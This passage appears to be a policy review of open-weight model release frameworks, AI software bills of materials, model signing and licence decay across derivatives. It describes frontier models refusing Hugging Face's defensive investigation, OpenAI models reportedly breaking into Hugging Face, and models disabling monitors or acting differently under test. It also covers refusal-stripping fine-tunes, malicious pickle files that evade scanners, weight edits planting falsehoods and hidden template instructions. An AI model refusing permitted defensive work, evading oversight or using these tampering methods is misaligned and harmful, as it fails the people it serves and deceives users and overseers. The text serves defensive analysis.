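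Developers that test a tampered model and also lower their risk threshold need to avoid counting the same risk twice. Suppose 80 points on some test marks serious danger, and Model A scores 55 as released and 75 after tampering. Comparing 75 with 80 leaves the same 5-point margin as comparing 55 with a lowered threshold of 60. But comparing 75 with 60 would count the effect of tampering twice. A developer that has tested the worst case should lower the threshold only for what the test left out, such as future attack methods and the loss of monitoring. Tse and colleagues call for both worst-case tests and lower thresholds but don't explain how to combine them.

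Resilience is also difficult to judge because it varies from place to place. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country on the same day. A bank with a large security team may be ready for a model when a small town's water company is not. A cautious developer would judge resilience by the least prepared places where the model could do serious damage, which would probably rule out more releases than Tse and colleagues intend.

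### Green, yellow and red

The evaluation stage puts each model into one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from versions that someone has modified for harm | Release the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access or offer the model through an API while deciding |
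| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release |

The green condition is stricter than it may look, because refusals alone can't satisfy it.

The yellow zone is difficult because its main safeguards are restrictions on access, which end when the developer publishes the weights. A yellow model should therefore stay restricted until new evidence or better defences move it into the green zone. The framework allows staged release for yellow models but doesn't specify what would justify the last stage. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the developer can only warn people and ask hosting sites and security teams for help.

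### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, as their example of a staged release. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, though the best closed models scored above 76%.

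Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments, and that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control use of the model after releasing the weights. When it released them on the evening of 28 August, Z.ai repeated that it had added two weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

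The order of the earlier stages is less clear. Tse and colleagues write that vetted partners evaluated the model before API access opened, but SemiAnalysis, quoting Z.ai's launch post, lists the API and Z.ai's coding subscription among the first ways to use the model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the partner programme covers only the sensitive exploit features, which may explain the difference. Ordinary customers could probably use the model from the start, but with those features restricted.

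Tse and colleagues also write that Z.ai published the weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. They cite Z.ai's post of 14 August, which could describe the plan but not what happened afterwards. Z.ai's later statement supports their account of the delay. Neither source gives the evaluation's findings. The model card gives hacking scores and describes the test settings in detail, but it has no refusal rates, tampering results or findings from the security partners.

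Z.ai had also announced the two-week period in advance. A delay is a safety check only if some result could extend it, and Z.ai doesn't seem to have said what that result would be. The framework doesn't give GLM-5.3's zone either. Staged release suggests yellow and full release green, so readers can't tell whether the risk fell during the two weeks or the period simply ended.

Two weeks was probably too short for defenders. Z.ai reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and 2,383 of them were still under embargo at the launch, according to news.baeke.info (2026). An embargo keeps a flaw's details secret, usually while maintainers prepare a fix, and security researchers commonly allow them 90 days. Some of the flaws may already have had fixes, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could use it to search the same projects for the rest.

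The licence adds little protection. According to IT之家, only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue need a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement covers some large cloud companies, but it won't stop criminals from using the model.

The delay was still a step forward. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. Concordia later published the framework with Z.ai, and Wagner gave feedback on it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

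The case also shows how hard it is to measure enabling capability. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and further training more than doubled its ExploitBench score within about two months. Any group with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power could in principle have done the same. Such a group could therefore have made GLM-5.2 at least as dangerous as GLM-5.3, but ordinary tests of GLM-5.2 would not have revealed this.

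### How other frameworks handle open release

Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases, but tests open-weight models more strictly. When considering whether to publish a model's weights, it trains the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the model's maximum capabilities. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model. This stricter testing has much the same effect as a lower threshold, without the double counting.

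Taken literally, Meta's rules would make it almost impossible to publish the weights of a high-risk model. The safeguards would have to reduce the risk to moderate even against attackers who fine-tune the model, and no known safeguard reliably withstands fine-tuning. Meta doesn't draw this conclusion. Its example of an acceptable safeguard is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a biological weapons test, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Those figures might be meaningful for a hosted model, but not for downloaded weights.

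Meta also defines most of its hacking thresholds by comparison with a world without frontier AI. This prevents the gradual increase in risk that can occur when each developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight model.

Meta's framework is more specific than Tse and colleagues' about what to publish. Meta commits to publishing a preparedness report for each frontier release, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision, and an updated report if it opens a previously closed model. It could soon have to publish such an update, since Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. The commitment to publish reports addresses a gap, as Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its earlier framework.

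NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk, updated to a second version in January 2025, resembles a checklist. Its seven objectives range from anticipating misuse to being transparent about it. Protecting the model from theft and collecting and responding to information about misuse after deployment are the two that fit open weights poorly. The second version covers open models and marginal risk in more detail, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer should keep the weights private.

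Thinking Machines proposed in July 2026 that developers choose "the most open option the evidence supports" and widen access as defences improve. It adds a useful stage between API access and open weights, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. A security team could adapt the model to its own software, and the provider could still monitor the work and end it. (Thinking Machines sells such a service.)

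When Thinking Machines released its open-weight model, Inkling, it relied on its own tests, four outside organisations and a version fine-tuned to stop refusing. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Its proposal describes this work clearly, but a reader who starts with the model card may learn less. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he expected from an American lab and the training-data document almost empty.

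In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose leaving most models fully open. For a frontier model that crosses a safety threshold but is valuable for science, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases like UK Biobank check who may use their records. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that doesn't give them a copy of the weights. Their institute, the Centre for Future Generations, adds that developers might limit some models to approved uses.

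Sandboxes are safer than restricted downloads, which a single leak can turn into open releases. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating online. But sandboxes cost more because they need servers and staff to check applications. Özcan and colleagues accept this and ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier.

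### Thresholds without numbers

Tse and colleagues give no figures for how much lower an open-weight threshold should be or how much risk a society can absorb. They want developers to judge the four dimensions together instead of setting a test for each. They present the framework as a starting point and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

Numerical measures of risk call for caution because tests become less informative over time, and a score that indicates danger one year may be ordinary the next. Nobody knows how to express resilience as a number that could be compared with a model's score on a hacking test, either.

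But without any figures, a developer can fit the judgement to the decision it already wants to make. Özcan and colleagues give an example of the uneven results from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but without a shared threshold, nobody could tell by comparing the two companies' decisions.

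A developer could accept that no universal number exists and still commit to its own conditions before testing starts. Thinking Machines lists the evidence needed to move between stages, and the conditions for stopping, among the questions it hasn't answered. For Model A, with invented details, the plan might be:

| Stage | Who can use A | Condition for the next stage | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
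| 1 | Twenty vetted security teams, through an API | Maintainers have fixed the serious flaws that the teams found, or have had 90 days to do so | A tampered version scores above 70 on the danger test |
| 2 | The public, through a monitored API | Three months of use reveal no serious misuse that the tests missed | People use A for a serious attack that it made much easier |
| 3 | Vetted researchers, who can fine-tune a hosted copy | Nobody gets a higher danger score than the developer did | Someone does |
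| 4 | Anyone, by download | – | Nothing can stop it now |

The 70 is ten points below the level of serious danger, to allow for the loss of monitoring and for future attacks. The ten-point margin is a guess, and the developer should say so. But if the developer published this table before stage 1 and the results after each stage, outsiders could see whether it had kept to the plan.

### Leaving out loss of control

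Loss of control means that people permanently lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

Meta expects loss of control to be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, but it still includes the risk in its framework. The warning signs it lists include a model behaving differently when it detects a test or disabling the software that monitors it.

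Meta's approach is better. Even if open release doesn't make loss of control more likely, it makes the problem harder to contain, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies. Tse and colleagues include ordinary faults in their list of risks partly for this reason.

Outside research on open weights may also reveal a problem sooner, but the framework should consider that when weighing the risk of loss of control rather than leave the risk out. Omitting it also makes the framework inconsistent, because the red lines it adopts from the general framework include loss of control. Testing for this risk is practical, too. Apollo Research checked Inkling for scheming and sabotage before Thinking Machines released the weights.

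### An author with an interest

Of the framework's eight named contributors, five work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and benefits from rules that let it continue. Z.ai's experience is valuable because a framework written entirely by outsiders might include requirements that no developer could meet. Some of the content also goes against Z.ai's interest, including lower thresholds and a recommendation for outside audits of models that exceed the closed frontier.

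The conflict of interest matters most in the account of GLM-5.3, where the framework presents a release by Z.ai, one of its authors, as good practice based on Z.ai's own announcement. An independent reviewer should have checked this account. Z.ai could still publish the evaluation, the zone it assigned to the model and the names of security partners who agree to be identified.

### What lower thresholds could cost

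Supporters of open release argue that withholding weights also harms people. After two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A stricter threshold for release might have made that model unavailable.

Researchers also depend on open weights. Thinking Machines notes that people would not know how shallow trained refusals are if researchers had been unable to examine open-weight models directly. Mark Zuckerberg, in Fortune's summary, warns more broadly against letting a handful of companies control powerful AI. Tse and colleagues accept much of this case. They list research, privacy, local languages and competition among the benefits, and they suggest that thresholds could rise if open-weight communities become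 good at finding and fixing dangers.

A lower threshold would probably hinder legitimate users more in some subjects than in others. In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same abilities as attackers, and many want to run a model on their own machines because their code and logs are confidential. Far fewer people need a downloadable model that can troubleshoot the production of a pathogen, and society can't patch human bodies as it patches software. It would make sense to lower the threshold furthest for biological weapons and less for hacking, where delaying release until defenders have fixed the worst flaws may be enough.

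Staged access can preserve some of the benefits, but only if it gives defenders what they need. Hugging Face had access to closed models through APIs, but the safeguards hindered its work. A trusted-access programme with fewer refusals could have solved that problem if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack.

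## What should an inventory of a model's components record?

A company that downloads Model B has to keep track of what the model contains, a job it could leave to the provider if it used a closed model through an API. If researchers discover a fault in Model A next year, the company needs to find out quickly that its appliance chatbot runs on a descendant of A. A model card may describe this ancestry in prose, but a business with hundreds of software products needs it in a form that a program can search.

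### Why a list of code libraries isn't enough

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including who made each one and how they fit together. The need for such lists became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Many companies didn't know which of their products contained Log4j, but could have found out by searching an SBOM for each product.

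The general standard is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026. Nine of its 17 data fields cover the SBOM itself, including its author and date. The other eight cover each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components.

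An ordinary SBOM for Model B would list the software that loads and runs the model. Many other language models use the same software, so their lists would look almost identical. Someone could replace Model B's weights with a poisoned copy, and the list would not change.

CISA's standard covers AI software but adds no fields for it. It also lets authors leave out files that aren't code. Model weights are numbers rather than code, so a developer could arguably omit them and still follow the standard.

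### The G7 agencies' list

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries had already proposed extra fields for AI. Germany's agency, BSI, published their *Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. In it, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines 50 elements in seven clusters, which supplement the general SBOM fields:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
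|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: who wrote it, when and with what tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, design and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's contents, source, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
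| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

Despite the name "minimum elements", the list is voluntary, and the agencies state that it creates no requirements or standards.

The Models cluster is the most relevant to someone who publishes weights. Model B's entries, with invented details, might be:

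| Element | What it records | Model B's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What the producer calls the model | Model B |
| Identifier | A unique reference that software can look up | Its Hugging Face address and the code for this exact revision |
| Version | Which release this is | 1.0 |
| Timestamp | Date of the latest update | 14 September 2026 |
| Producer | Companies that did the pretraining, later training or fine-tuning | A's developer and B's developer |
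| Description | Abilities, limitations and lineage | Answers questions about appliances. Invents part numbers for models made before 2015. Fine-tuned from Model A 1.2, partly on text from X. |
| Hash value | A fingerprint of the weights | One string for each file |
| Hash algorithm | How to recompute the fingerprint | SHA-256 |
| Properties | Architecture and size | Transformer, 50 billion active parameters |
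| Input-output properties | Types of data, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and preparation of the input | Text in and out, 128,000 tokens, A's tokenizer |
| Training properties | Training methods | Supervised fine-tuning of A |
| Licence | Terms of use, and which parts are open | Apache 2.0. Weights open, training data closed. |
| External references | Links to other documents | Model cards for A and B |

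Lineage appears only in the free-text description, which is a weakness for open-weight models. A developer could describe the model's abilities without saying which model it was built from. Even a developer who did name the parent model might do so in a sentence that a search program would misread.

The Metadata cluster partly solves this, because it has a structured way to record that one component is "largely derived" from another. That would link B to A, but it would be a poor fit for X, the closed model that generated two-thirds of B's fine-tuning examples, because B contains none of X's weights. CISA's July standard is narrower still, because it defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to operate.

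*Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), proposes separate lineage fields for models and datasets. This is the better design for open-weight models because a security team could search one field for every model descended from a given model.

### The inventory for Model B

Suppose that B's developer fine-tuned A by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and published it together with a copy of A. The full inventory needs more than the model entry:

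| Component | What B's developer can record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Model A 1.2, its source, download date and hashes | How A's developer produced them, beyond A's card |
| Adapter | Version, hash and training settings | Nothing |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Copied unchanged from A, with a matching hash | Which text A's developer used to build it |
| Configuration | Default settings, and the template that formats each conversation for the model | Nothing |
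| Support records | 200,000 private examples, their dates, a hash and whether they contain personal data | Nothing |
| Text from X | 400,000 examples, collected from 2 June to 9 July 2026, and a hash | Whether X changed during those weeks, and what its provider trained it on |
| A's training data | A link to A's card | The full list of sources, and any hash |
| Inference software, which runs the model | The versions B's developer tested, with their own SBOM | What each user actually runs |
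| Licences | Apache 2.0 for A and B, and the terms of X's provider | The terms covering every web page in A's training data |

Almost all the missing information about the release itself originates with A's or X's developer, so B's developer should mark it "unknown", as in the model card. CISA also asks SBOM authors to distinguish unknown information from information they are withholding, and recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential details.

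Hashing the private support records is worthwhile even though nobody outside the company can see them. If an auditor later asks which data went into B, the developer can show a file whose hash matches the inventory, but only if it has kept an exact copy. Friedman and Leiserson warn that hashing can be difficult for very large datasets and for collections such as documents in a shared repository.

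The inventory should record a separate hash for the configuration because small text files can change a model's behaviour. For example, an attacker could add hidden instructions to the conversation template without changing the weights.

The developer only partly controls which inference software is used. B's developer may have tested the model with one program on its own servers, while a customer runs it with another on a laptop. The developer can complete the entries for the files it publishes, so whoever builds a product with B has to add entries for the rest of the system, including any search tools or databases connected to the model.

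Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are in wide use for SBOMs, and both can hold records of models and datasets. In CycloneDX, part of B's entry might be:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Model B",
  "version": "1.0",
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model",
       "name": "Model A",
       "version": "1.2"}
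    ]
  }
}
```

A program searching for descendants of Model A 1.2 would find B through the "ancestors" field. The inventory would list X in the entry for the dataset that X generated.

### Malicious model files

Some model files can harm the computer that loads them. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data. Python runs those instructions while it loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

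In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. One of them connected the user's computer to an outside server, whose operator could then control the computer. JFrog thought researchers might have been responsible for that model, though it said researchers shouldn't publish working attacks.

A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way and put harmful instructions near the beginning. The files were broken, but Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the error. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report. To ReversingLabs, the models looked more like a test of the technique than an active attack.

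These cases prove that the method works but are little evidence of how often it harms anyone. Scanner totals don't establish that rate either. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had flagged 51,700 models after checking 1.41 million repositories, or a little under 4%. Its count combined unsafe files with suspicious ones, and legitimate models can trigger a warning.

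An inventory should record the format of each weight file. Safetensors, a newer format than pickle, stores only numbers and labels, so opening the file can't run hidden instructions. A cautious company could refuse pickle files altogether. The inventory should also list any Python code in the repository, because some models need their own code to run.

Someone can make a model harmful without adding malicious code to it. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the altered model under the group's name with one letter missing. The edit hardly changed the model's score on a standard test of toxic language, and a malware scanner would not have detected it. This was a demonstration, but the same method could spread subtler falsehoods.

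### How hashes and signatures work

A hash lets a user check that a file has not changed:

1. B's developer runs a weight file through an algorithm such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
2. The developer publishes the string.
3. A user downloads the file, runs the same algorithm and compares the two strings.

There is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

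The weakness is in the second step. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can replace both the file and the hash beside it, and the user's check will succeed. A digital signature helps with this:

1. The developer creates two linked keys, keeping one private and publishing the other.
2. It hashes every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
3. It uses the private key to sign the list.
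4. The user checks the signature with the public key, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

The attacker can still replace the files but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The user also needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the developer. If the only copy of that key is on the hijacked page, the attacker can replace it too.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool signs all of a model's files together, so nobody can quietly swap just the tokenizer. Developers can use their own keys or a service called Sigstore, which ties each signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, developers don't have to guard a private key for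 years. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the files, but not that the signer is honest or the model is safe. Mithril could have signed its altered GPT-J-6B under its own name, and the signature would have been valid. A user would have noticed the problem only by checking whether the signer was EleutherAI. If B's developer unknowingly trained B on poisoned data, the hash and signature would still pass every check.

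Hashes also stop being useful for comparison once someone modifies the model. When the maker of Model C compresses B, the new weight file has a completely different hash. Converting B to another file format has the same effect, even if every weight keeps its value. So a hash can confirm that a file is B, but it can't rule out that a model was derived from B. C's maker should record the hashes of the files it started from and sign the new ones.

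### Which rules reach downloaded weights?

No provision below requires an SBOM for AI by name, but several affect companies that build products with open-weight models:

| Provision | Do downloaded weights count as a component? | Who must keep or supply the record? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Yes | The organisation using the model, for its own inventory | Voluntary |
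| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Unclear | The manufacturer of the finished product, for authorities on request | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| US defence authorisation act, section 1513 | Yes, explicitly | Defence contractors, though the Act sets no format | Depends on Defense Department rules |
| The same act, section 1532 | Yes, if DeepSeek developed them | Contractors have to know the origin; the Act specifies no record | In force |
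| General Services Administration's AI clause | Apparently, for large language models | The prime contractor | In effect since 19 October 2026 |

NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, includes "value chain and component integration" among the 12 risks it covers. An organisation may build on data, models or software whose origin it can't trace, or on suppliers it never vetted. NIST suggests that an inventory include the underlying foundation model, its version and how the organisation gets access to it, along with the data's origin and any known problems. It also suggests reassessing risk after fine-tuning someone else's model. A company using B would follow this advice by recording both B and A, but nobody upstream has to give it the information.

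The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected hardware sold in the EU. CISA notes that manufacturers must include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03183* (2024) gives them an early idea of what the SBOM should contain. The Act defines software as computer code and doesn't mention weights, so a manufacturer could argue that a downloaded model is data rather than software.

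If a washing-machine maker builds B into its app, the safer reading is that it should list B's weights, because the app can't answer questions without them. But the SBOM only has to cover "top-level dependencies", the components that the app uses directly, so it would list B but might leave out A. The manufacturer also has to take care when it chooses outside components, including free ones, so it has reason to ask about A anyway.

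U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is much clearer about weights. It directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to require contractors to follow it. The framework covers components including source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". The duties fall on companies with a defence contract or similar agreement to develop, deploy, store or host the technology. A contractor that builds A into a military system therefore has duties, but A's developer has none if it only posted the weights online.

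A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide policy against threats including "model serialization attacks", which are attacks through saved model files such as pickles. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, expects the new security requirements to reach deep into the supply chain, whatever a supplier's size. That is plausible, because a contractor will pass its duties on to its own suppliers where it can, but it can't pass them on to a stranger whose weights it downloaded for free.

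Lineage matters most for complying with the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, which bars defence contractors from using AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, in their contract work. The ban on contractors extends to other Chinese companies only if the Secretary of Defense finds a national security risk and issues guidance, although both Freshfields and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describe it as covering Chinese developers more widely. The Secretary can also waive the bans for purposes such as research and testing.

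The section covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek but doesn't explicitly cover another company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model. Such a fine-tune still consists mostly of DeepSeek's weights, so a careful contractor would treat it as banned. The case for treating a model as banned is weaker if it only learned from DeepSeek's answers. Without a lineage record, a contractor wouldn't know to ask whether the ban applies to either kind of model.

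The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, revised its AI clause several times in 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used to perform a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It would also have banned foreign AI components, including open-source data and research, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). That ban would presumably have covered an American company's fine-tune of Qwen.

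In June, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models and placed the duties on prime contractors, which contract directly with the government. This version exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). This could remove the entries a buyer most needs, because many of the largest developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets.

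In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to GSA's AI clause, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a "deviation" from its purchasing regulations. A deviation can be used before formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the final language includes some changes that industry groups wanted. Before using downloaded weights, a contractor should check the version of the clause in its own contract for limits on foreign or open-source models.

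### Cost, tools and adoption

Friedman and Leiserson found that AI inventories are in use, but adoption is still early. Several companies sell tools to create them, and at least two open-source projects serve the same purpose. More than one major contractor claims to keep such inventories internally, partly in case the government starts to require them. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* translates the G7 elements into a vocabulary that software can process.

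This is weak evidence of adoption, since the contractors are unnamed and nobody has counted the users. Ordinary SBOMs are much more established. More than 24 products were registered for a CISA showcase in 2024, and one company's tracker lists 88 related standards and regulations.

The memo contains no cost figures. For a small developer like B's, the cost should be modest, because it already has the records for most entries and software can compute the hashes. But tools can collect only what someone has written down, so improving them wouldn't fill every gap in the automated inventories of Hugging Face models.

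Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum if none of it is mandatory, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They also object that the agencies didn't consult broadly with industry and other users when creating it. Their own starting list has 21 fields for models and datasets. Names, versions and licences are relatively easy to provide, though even names can be ambiguous. A dataset's original sources, country of origin and processing history are much harder to provide.

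Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years and now advises industry on supply-chain risk, so he has a stake in how these inventories develop. The criticism is still persuasive. Two companies could both claim to follow the G7 list while disclosing almost no comparable information. For open-weight models, it would be better to start with a short list that every developer completes, which includes lineage and allows "unknown" or "withheld" as answers where necessary.

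Under their plan, buyers would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it, in whatever format they like. Meanwhile, a working group of companies, researchers and agencies would agree on the fields of a standard inventory, which contracts could later require. Their model legislation allows 540 days to finish the list of fields and another 180 to put it into purchasing rules, about two years in total.

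The first part suits a company buying a closed model, which can question its supplier, but it works badly for downloaded weights. The company using B has no contract with A's developer, who may not answer its emails or may no longer exist. B's developer can partly fix this by publishing its inventory in the same repository as the weights, with A's inventory copied in, so that the record survives if A's page disappears.

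## Who must update the documentation when a model is modified and passed on?

In most cases, nobody has to update the documentation. If the maker of Model B, a fine-tune of Model A, published it with an unedited copy of A's card, it would probably break no EU rule on general-purpose models, and A's developer would have no duty to check. California's training-data law probably requires B's maker to post a summary of its data, but not to repeat any tests. Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, requires people who change a file and pass it on to state that they changed it, but not how.

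The makers of B and C should update the documentation anyway, because nobody else knows what they did to the model.

### Which statements in A's card stop being true

| Statement in A's card | For Model B | For Model C |
|---|---|---|
| A hash for each file | False for every file that changed | False |
| 30 trillion training tokens, without pages containing questions from 12 benchmarks | Incomplete. B also learned from 600 million new tokens, which may include such questions. | Also omits the other merged model's data |
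| Model Q scored answers during safety training | True, but X also influenced B | True, but omits X and the other model's ancestors |
| Refused 96% of direct harmful requests and 90% of the role-play versions | False: 88% and 71% | Unknown until someone tests C |
| Invented a citation in about one in five answers on US case law | Unknown, because nobody repeated the test | Unknown |
| Do not use the model to rank job applicants | Still good advice | Still good advice, if C's maker passes it on |
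| Report faults to A's developer | A's developer can't correct B | A's developer may never have heard of C |

The history in A's card stays true but becomes incomplete. Copying the test results is more dangerous, because "refused 90%" looks just as precise on B's page, where the true figure is 71%. The template by Chae and colleagues lets a derivative's maker refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word. The maker should also mark which of the parent's statements still hold.

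### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

B's refusal rates are invented, but real models' refusal rates have fallen in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on widely used, harmless instruction datasets. Both models then answered harmful requests more often, although the increase was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples.

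Casper and colleagues cite that study and five from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that modification can bring out harmful behaviour even in models that were fairly safe when released. Some of those studies concern deliberate tampering.

This research shows that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the derivatives people download. B's maker therefore can't use someone else's study to estimate how much B's safeguards have weakened, and has to run its own test.

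One test may not be enough if B's maker retrains the model regularly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that results for one fine-tuned version don't describe the next, and treats expected performance as a property of the whole training recipe. An auditor would need the recipe and the data to repeat the training. For recipes like those it studied, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing.

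Fine-tuning B would take longer, about 110 hours per run on one H100 processor at half its peak speed, or 14 hours on eight. A company could still train five copies and report the range of refusal rates instead of a single figure.

### How use restrictions disappear

Some developers attach ethical restrictions to their models, such as a ban on using them to exploit people. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often public evidence of these restrictions survives when others build on the models.

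They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. They identified the links from labelled fields in model cards, phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and naming habits such as adding "GGUF" to a compressed copy. They then used rules to sort the models by whether their licence information included ethical restrictions. According to human labels, 96% of the models the rules flagged had restrictions, and the rules flagged 91% of the models that had them.

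The study started from 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and followed 133,812 descendants over as many as ten steps. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps ≈ 0.5^(h / 1.31)

On this curve, about 59% of models show the restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. If A had carried a restriction, a typical model two steps away, like C, would have had about a one in three chance of showing it.

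Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record had enough evidence to determine a model's status. It did for only 38% of models after one step. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models from that step on lack sufficient evidence. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since 62% of direct descendants already lack sufficient evidence.

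Merging makes the loss of licence restrictions slightly worse. When a merged model had both restricted and unrestricted parents, its maker chose a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with usable licence information were restricted. The models' ages might explain part of the difference.

For comparison, the study followed Python software packages that depend on code under the GPL, a licence that requires derivative works to keep its terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, average licence strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps and roughly levelled off after that. Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the way people reuse models, not from openness itself, since software packages record their dependencies in a form that programs can read. The comparison is loose, because the GPL itself encourages people to keep its terms and the software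 measure covered licence strictness in general, not ethical restrictions.

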